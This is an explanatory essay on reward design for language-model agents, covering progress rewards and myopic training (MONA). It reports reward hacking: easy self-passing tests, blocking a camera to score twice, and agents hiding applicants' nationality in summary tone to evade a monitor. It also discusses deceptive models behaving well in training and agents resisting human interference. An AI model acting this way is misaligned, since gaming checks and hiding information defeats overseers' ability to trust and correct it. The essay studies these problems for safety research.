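A passing run always earns a reward of 1.25, and a failing one earns at most 0.25 however much partial progress it makes, so an agent that can pass every time should still do so. An agent also can't increase its total reward by looping, because the total depends only on the final state.

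The reward can make a safe failure worth more than a risky attempt to pass. Suppose an agent has reached a progress score of 0.9 but can't pass without rewriting its work. The rewrite has a 10% chance of passing and otherwise destroys all its progress. Stopping earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, while the rewrite earns 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on average. The agent therefore does better under this reward by stopping, although an outcome reward would favour the rewrite.

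Hu and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible only if the two policies' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, even the better policy may succeed less than 20% of the time, in which case the limit doesn't rule out a reversal. The ranking of failures also depends entirely on how well Φ measures progress. To make the measure harder to exploit, the researchers admit a task only if all 14 attempts to game it score zero, and they keep the scoring program separate from the one that decides whether a run passes.

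Researchers compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with each reward, then testing it on 18 expert-written computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Reward | Average score (0 to 1) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 1 |
| Progress score added at every turn | 0.29 | 1 |
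| TEV | 0.29 | 2 |

The advantage is one additional task solved. The outcome reward used 16.7 GPU-hours per training step, compared with 9.0 for TEV, probably because training discards groups with equal rewards and has to replace them. Adding the whole progress score at every turn, instead of the change in it, produced longer runs that more often ran out of context before the agent submitted its work.

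A 27-billion-parameter model trained with TEV solved five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five, but had higher average scores of 0.62 and 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the TEV model. The main results don't include a version of this model trained only on outcomes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much came from the new training tasks.

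### When the bonus takes over

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards but harder to collect and easier to exploit. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) warns that mixing the two can make training unstable.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), agents in the household text game ALFWorld had to predict what they would observe next. At each step, they received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy. These bonuses could add up to at most 0.1 over a run, while completing the task earned 10 points.

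All eleven runs that kept the prediction bonus under standard GRPO collapsed, across several model sizes and settings. An agent can make its observations easy to predict by doing nothing useful, and the ALFWorld agents ended up making almost perfect predictions while completing almost no tasks.

The cause is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but six earn a bonus of 0.02 and two earn 0.06. Their advantages are −0.58 and 1.73, respectively. Making the bonuses ten times smaller leaves these advantages unchanged, because it also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. A tiny bonus can therefore affect training about two-thirds as strongly as the one success in the earlier example, whose advantage was 2.65.

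Wang confirmed that cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't prevent the collapse. Removing only the division prevented it and brought the agents back to the level of those trained without a bonus. But in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, no version that used predictions as a reward measurably beat comparable training without them.

Hu and colleagues argue that TEV avoids this collapse because its potential measures real progress towards the correct result. That is plausible, since an agent can't raise the score by standing still. The way they calculate advantages may also matter. Their paper gives the GRPO formula with the division by the group's standard deviation, but its description of the training procedure mentions only subtracting the group's mean. In Wang's experiments, leaving out the division was enough to prevent the collapse.

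### How far outcome rewards can go

The strongest argument for outcome rewards is that they have worked well at scale. *Lean4AgenticRL* notes that simple checks of the final result have been enough to bring out reasoning abilities in language models, without a learned reward model. Outcome rewards also need only one reliable check per task, so a designer has fewer checks to get right than with step-by-step rewards. An agent can still exploit a weak check, as METR found when models cheated on its tests.

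Groups without a success also become rarer as models improve. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, only about 6% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Larger groups also help. With a 5% success rate, all the attempts in a group of 64 fail only about 4% of the time. A developer with plenty of computing power can therefore rely on outcome rewards for tasks that the model sometimes completes, and move to harder tasks as it improves.

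More attempts help much less when the model succeeds only once in a thousand tries, because 94% of groups of 64 attempts contain no success. The developer can instead train the model on easier versions of the task first or reward partial progress. Rewarding partial progress is better if a program can measure it accurately and easier versions would leave out what makes the task hard.

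## Is it safer to train agents to be short-sighted?

Short-sighted training can make an agent safer by removing the benefit of preparing a harmful plan whose reward comes later. Experiments on small tasks support this. But the agent then depends on someone else to foresee the long-term effects of its actions. Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee that the agent will think only one step ahead.

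### When missing a distant reward is useful

Missing a distant reward is good if the reward is a mistake. Suppose the fork has a third branch, where the agent can spend its first step tampering with the device that counts its points. This earns nothing immediately, but at time 5 the device records 100 points for work the agent never did. At γ = 0.99, tampering is worth 95.1, walking to the prize 9.5, and taking the single point 1. An agent that plans well therefore tampers, and extra computing power makes it more likely to find this plan.

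Potential-based shaping can't prevent tampering, because it preserves the ranking of plans under the measured reward, and tampering ranks first. Setting γ = 0 removes the agent's reason to tamper, but also its reason to walk to the prize.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes agents that plan in an imagined world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent works out the best action in the imagined world, then takes the same action in the real one. The first example is a planner with a short time horizon, which ignores anything that happens later. Holtman is mainly concerned with slightly misspecified goals, which a powerful agent might achieve perfectly while causing great harm. A short horizon rules out harmful plans whose benefits to the agent's goal would come only after the horizon.

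But a planner that ignores everything after its horizon would accept any amount of later damage in return for a small gain before the horizon. A very capable agent might also do serious harm within the horizon.

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents addresses the first of these problems. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after careful thought. The overseer can care about the distant future even if the agent considers only the next rating.

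The post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains why this might also prevent manipulation. An agent that wants high future ratings has a reason to deceive its overseer, but one that judges each plan by what the overseer would think of it now would give deceptive plans a low score. The post compares this to a person who takes pride in being honest and wouldn't trick someone they admire into thinking they're honest, even if they were sure the trick would work.

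### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues turned these ideas into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want, using at least two steps that work only in combination. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The task gives its usual immediate reward, which is often zero.
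3. An overseer judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a rule written by hand.
4. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to the sum of the reward and the approval. Later rewards and approvals have no effect on it.

The agent therefore learns the policy

π(s) = argmaxₐ [ r(s,a) + approval(s,a) ]

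An overseer at the fork who approves of the walk doesn't need to know that tampering is dangerous. As long as tampering doesn't look like a useful step towards the prize, the overseer gives it an approval of about 0, and the agent chooses the walk.

In one-step planning, the overseer's approval replaces the value estimate, much like a potential equal to V*. If the approval equals γ times the expected V* of the next state, the formula becomes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the measured reward. But at the fork, V* includes the 100 false points, so this approval would give tampering 95.1 and the agent would tamper. MONA is safer than ordinary training only if the overseer's estimate leaves out such plans.

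Another of their theorems covers an imperfect overseer. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Suppose an expert always takes the single point out of habit, but would finish the walk if someone put them on the path. The approval for the first step is then 9.5, so the agent walks and does much better than the expert. If the expert would turn back instead, the approval is 0 and the agent takes the single point too. MONA makes only one step of improvement on the expert's policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can keep improving on its own policy.

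Farquhar and colleagues also analyse which parts of the future an agent has an incentive to control. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control all later states, because each action can raise every later reward. MONA limits this incentive to the immediate result of the action and the reward and approval for it. The agent still has a reason to make a bad action look good to the overseer, so MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step.

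### Tests with language models

Two of the three test environments used agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. The researchers gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the first environment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model graded the tests for correctness, but its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests that its program could easily pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

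In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan interviews Lindner, one of MONA's designers, and asks why the MONA agent didn't also write easy tests. If the grader had scored only correctness, easy tests would have earned as much as thorough ones. Lindner replies that the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, as a person would. The team didn't try a grader that scored only correctness. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the grader probably provided the incentive to write good ones.

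In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The summary wasn't supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

The agent with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's decisions changed too, so its summaries must have carried the information in a hidden form. In one example, the summary described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality,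 and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

It is less clear that the monitor taught the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid it. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

Results were inconclusive in another environment, where two bidders could collude at auctions. Agents with ordinary training tried colluding but didn't keep it up, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

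### Tampering with a camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box, so it can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box.

In the main experiment, the approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. Because that policy would never use a blocked camera to score again, blocking the camera earned no extra approval. The fully myopic agent did the task as intended, while agents trained with a long enough horizon blocked the camera.

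Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original team's released data to check the results for neural-network agents, then tried a less perfect overseer. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour or hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the overseer's approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
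|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published figures but aren't an independent replication, because Heath didn't retrain those agents. The last row is weak evidence about safety, because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and failed at the task most of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make this agent competent, or it might bring the hacking back.

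### What the approval can depend on

The approval has to be based on a prediction of what will happen, not on observing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each summary and using its reward as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model used that signal in its decisions. Training was still myopic, but the approval now included the later reward that MONA is meant to exclude.

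Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on actual results. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. This is very restrictive, so they expect that predicting how useful an action will be if the agent carries on will often be better. At the other extreme, an overseer who runs the whole task and calculates the approval from the final reward is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

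The progress rewards for language-model agents can fail in the same way. Scoring each step doesn't make training myopic if the agent still maximises the sum of the scores, and the training isn't MONA if the scores are based on what happened later.

### How long should a step be?

The designer also has to decide how much the agent may do between approvals. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. For a research task, this might mean letting the agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of waiting a day for the result. Agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, and hourly approval of such a task would mean about 40 approvals.

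Another option is to keep the steps short but let training count rewards a few steps ahead. When the researchers added random noise to the overseer's approval in Camera Dropbox, the myopic agent often failed, but agents with a somewhat longer horizon did the task well without blocking the camera. Lindner recalls a safe range of roughly 5 to 15 steps in one case. The researchers could find the upper end of this range because they knew what tampering looked like. A designer who can't recognise it wouldn't know when the horizon had become too long.

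A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance either. Suppose one path earns 1, −10 and 100 points in turn, and another earns −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and earns 91 points in total. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and earns −91. For similar reasons, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out hacks that take longer than the horizon. An agent can take the first step of a hack for some other reason and then be close enough to complete it within its horizon.

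### The cost in performance

MONA agents can miss good plans that their overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

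Filan thinks the example exaggerates the disadvantage, because commentators found the move unusual but soon began to see its point. Lindner similarly argues that he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself. An overseer who can judge better than they can invent could train an agent that outperforms them. Filan suggests testing this by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far it surpasses its overseer. Such a test would measure the disadvantage much better than examples can.

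The argument is weaker if the overseer lacks the concepts needed to judge a plan. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an agent that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considering an experiment its overseer can't understand. The overseer could ask a team of experts or a prediction market. But market traders who noticed a hack might correctly predict a high reward without saying that it was undeserved, and the overseer would then approve the hack.

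Even in ordinary tasks, errors in approval can substantially reduce a MONA agent's performance, because they affect the agent in the same way that errors in the potential affect a planner of depth 1.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In 2025, they advised against using it for the systems of the time, whose hacks people could usually detect and correct. They intended it for systems that people can no longer check reliably. If the measured reward is wrong, earning less of it may be an improvement, as it was in the programming task.

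### Does the overseer end up doing the planning?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training shifts the planning from the agent to the overseer without making it safer. To approve an action, the overseer has to imagine where it leads and judge the outcome, so an outcome can mislead the overseer before it happens. In Ngo's example, an AI system is writing a book that will contain propaganda for AI. The overseer approves each paragraph, starting with the first, after imagining the finished book and either expecting it to sell well or finding it persuasive.

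Lindner agrees that such a policy could be the best one under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it because the first steps of a hack usually look odd to a person and so earn less approval than ordinary progress. Filan describes three kinds of overseer. One who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the hack, and neither will one who foresees both the reward and how the agent gets it. The third kind is the dangerous one, who correctly predicts a good result without seeing how the agent will bring it about. In Filan's example, the agent hands a task to a company or another program, and the overseer expects this to succeed without knowing how.

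Lindner considers this third kind of overseer unlikely, but people often approve plans this way. A manager who hires a contractor with a good record may expect a good result without knowing how the contractor will achieve it. Overseers would therefore need to withhold approval when they can't explain why a plan should work, which would make the agent less useful.

Defenders of myopic training also argue that errors in approval do less damage than errors in a long-run reward. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong reward searches for the plan that best exploits the error, whereas a wrong approval directly affects only one action. The argument is reasonable if the errors are random. But if the overseer misjudges every step of a plan in the same way, it will approve each step and the agent will carry out the whole plan.

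Judging in advance is also more work. In ordinary training, an overseer who doesn't know whether an email was a good idea can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but under MONA the overseer has to decide without it. An agent that considers many plans per second would need far more judgements than people could provide, so a trained model would have to make most of them. Heath's pilot is only an early attempt to measure how much that model's mistakes would matter.

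### Myopic training and myopic thinking

An agent may not pursue a distant reward because it can't plan that far or because it has nothing to gain from it. An agent that has a long-run goal but a slow computer is harmless only until someone gives it a faster one. A MONA agent may be able to plan a hack, but training never reinforces the first step of a hack because of the later reward. Greater ability alone doesn't remove this protection, but a long-run goal from another source would.

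Training can leave such a goal in place because it acts on behaviour, not directly on the reasons for it. A model with a goal in the distant future may do exactly what its overseer approves of at every step because it expects good behaviour to get it deployed. Myopic training would strengthen that behaviour just as it would in a model whose only goal was the next approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" from other training may pursue hacks that MONA doesn't encourage. In 2023, Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguished the period over which training pushes a model to earn reward from the period covered by the model's own goals, which may be longer.

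*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that an agent that maximizes only its present reward may still act as if it valued future reward. In its example, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point in this episode but takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that maximizes only its reward in the present episode should press it. Not pressing it would mean giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model does when it behaves well during training.

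Such an agent might still refrain from pressing the button if it believes that the agent in the previous episode reasons exactly as it does. Each gets 1 − 10 = −9 if both press and 0 if neither does. The agent might also refrain if it doesn't know which step it is on. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step, it expects to lose points by pressing.

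These examples show that setting γ to 0 in the training objective isn't enough to prove that an agent is myopic. Developers would also have to examine how the agent makes decisions, or test it in situations where short-sighted and far-sighted agents behave differently. However, the examples require an agent that reasons about copies of itself or about where it is in time, and they don't show how often training produces one.

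### Agents trained on long-run results

The opposite approach is to reward agents for what they achieve over long periods and let them work out the steps. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that this would be dangerous if the agents could plan better than people. Such an agent could secure more reward by preventing people from interfering with it, and it might behave well in safety tests it recognised. Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments ban the building of sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

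The argument depends on what the trained agent pursues, and good results in training don't show what that is. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of motivation that could fit a model's training equally well. A "fitness-seeker" wants influence over how the model behaves once deployed, or something that closely leads to that influence, such as a high reward. A "schemer" wants the influence as a means to some further end. A third possibility is a mixture of other motives that happens to produce the same behaviour.

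Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate some of these motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. They then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader more often.

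This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model pursues, at least in that run. It doesn't show that long tasks caused the change, because it compares earlier and later stages of training rather than short and long horizons. A model that is trying to get a high score on its present task also isn't necessarily planning beyond it. But if the task lasts a week, the model has a week in which tampering could raise its score.

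The MONA experiments did vary the horizon while keeping the rewards the same, but they measured only what the agents did, on two-step tasks and a small grid. It would be more informative to combine the two methods by training the same model on the same long tasks with different horizons, then testing whose wishes it follows. Lindner said in 2025 that the follow-up he most wanted was a more realistic test. Language-model agents are now capable enough for one, though he said they had been too weak when the project began.
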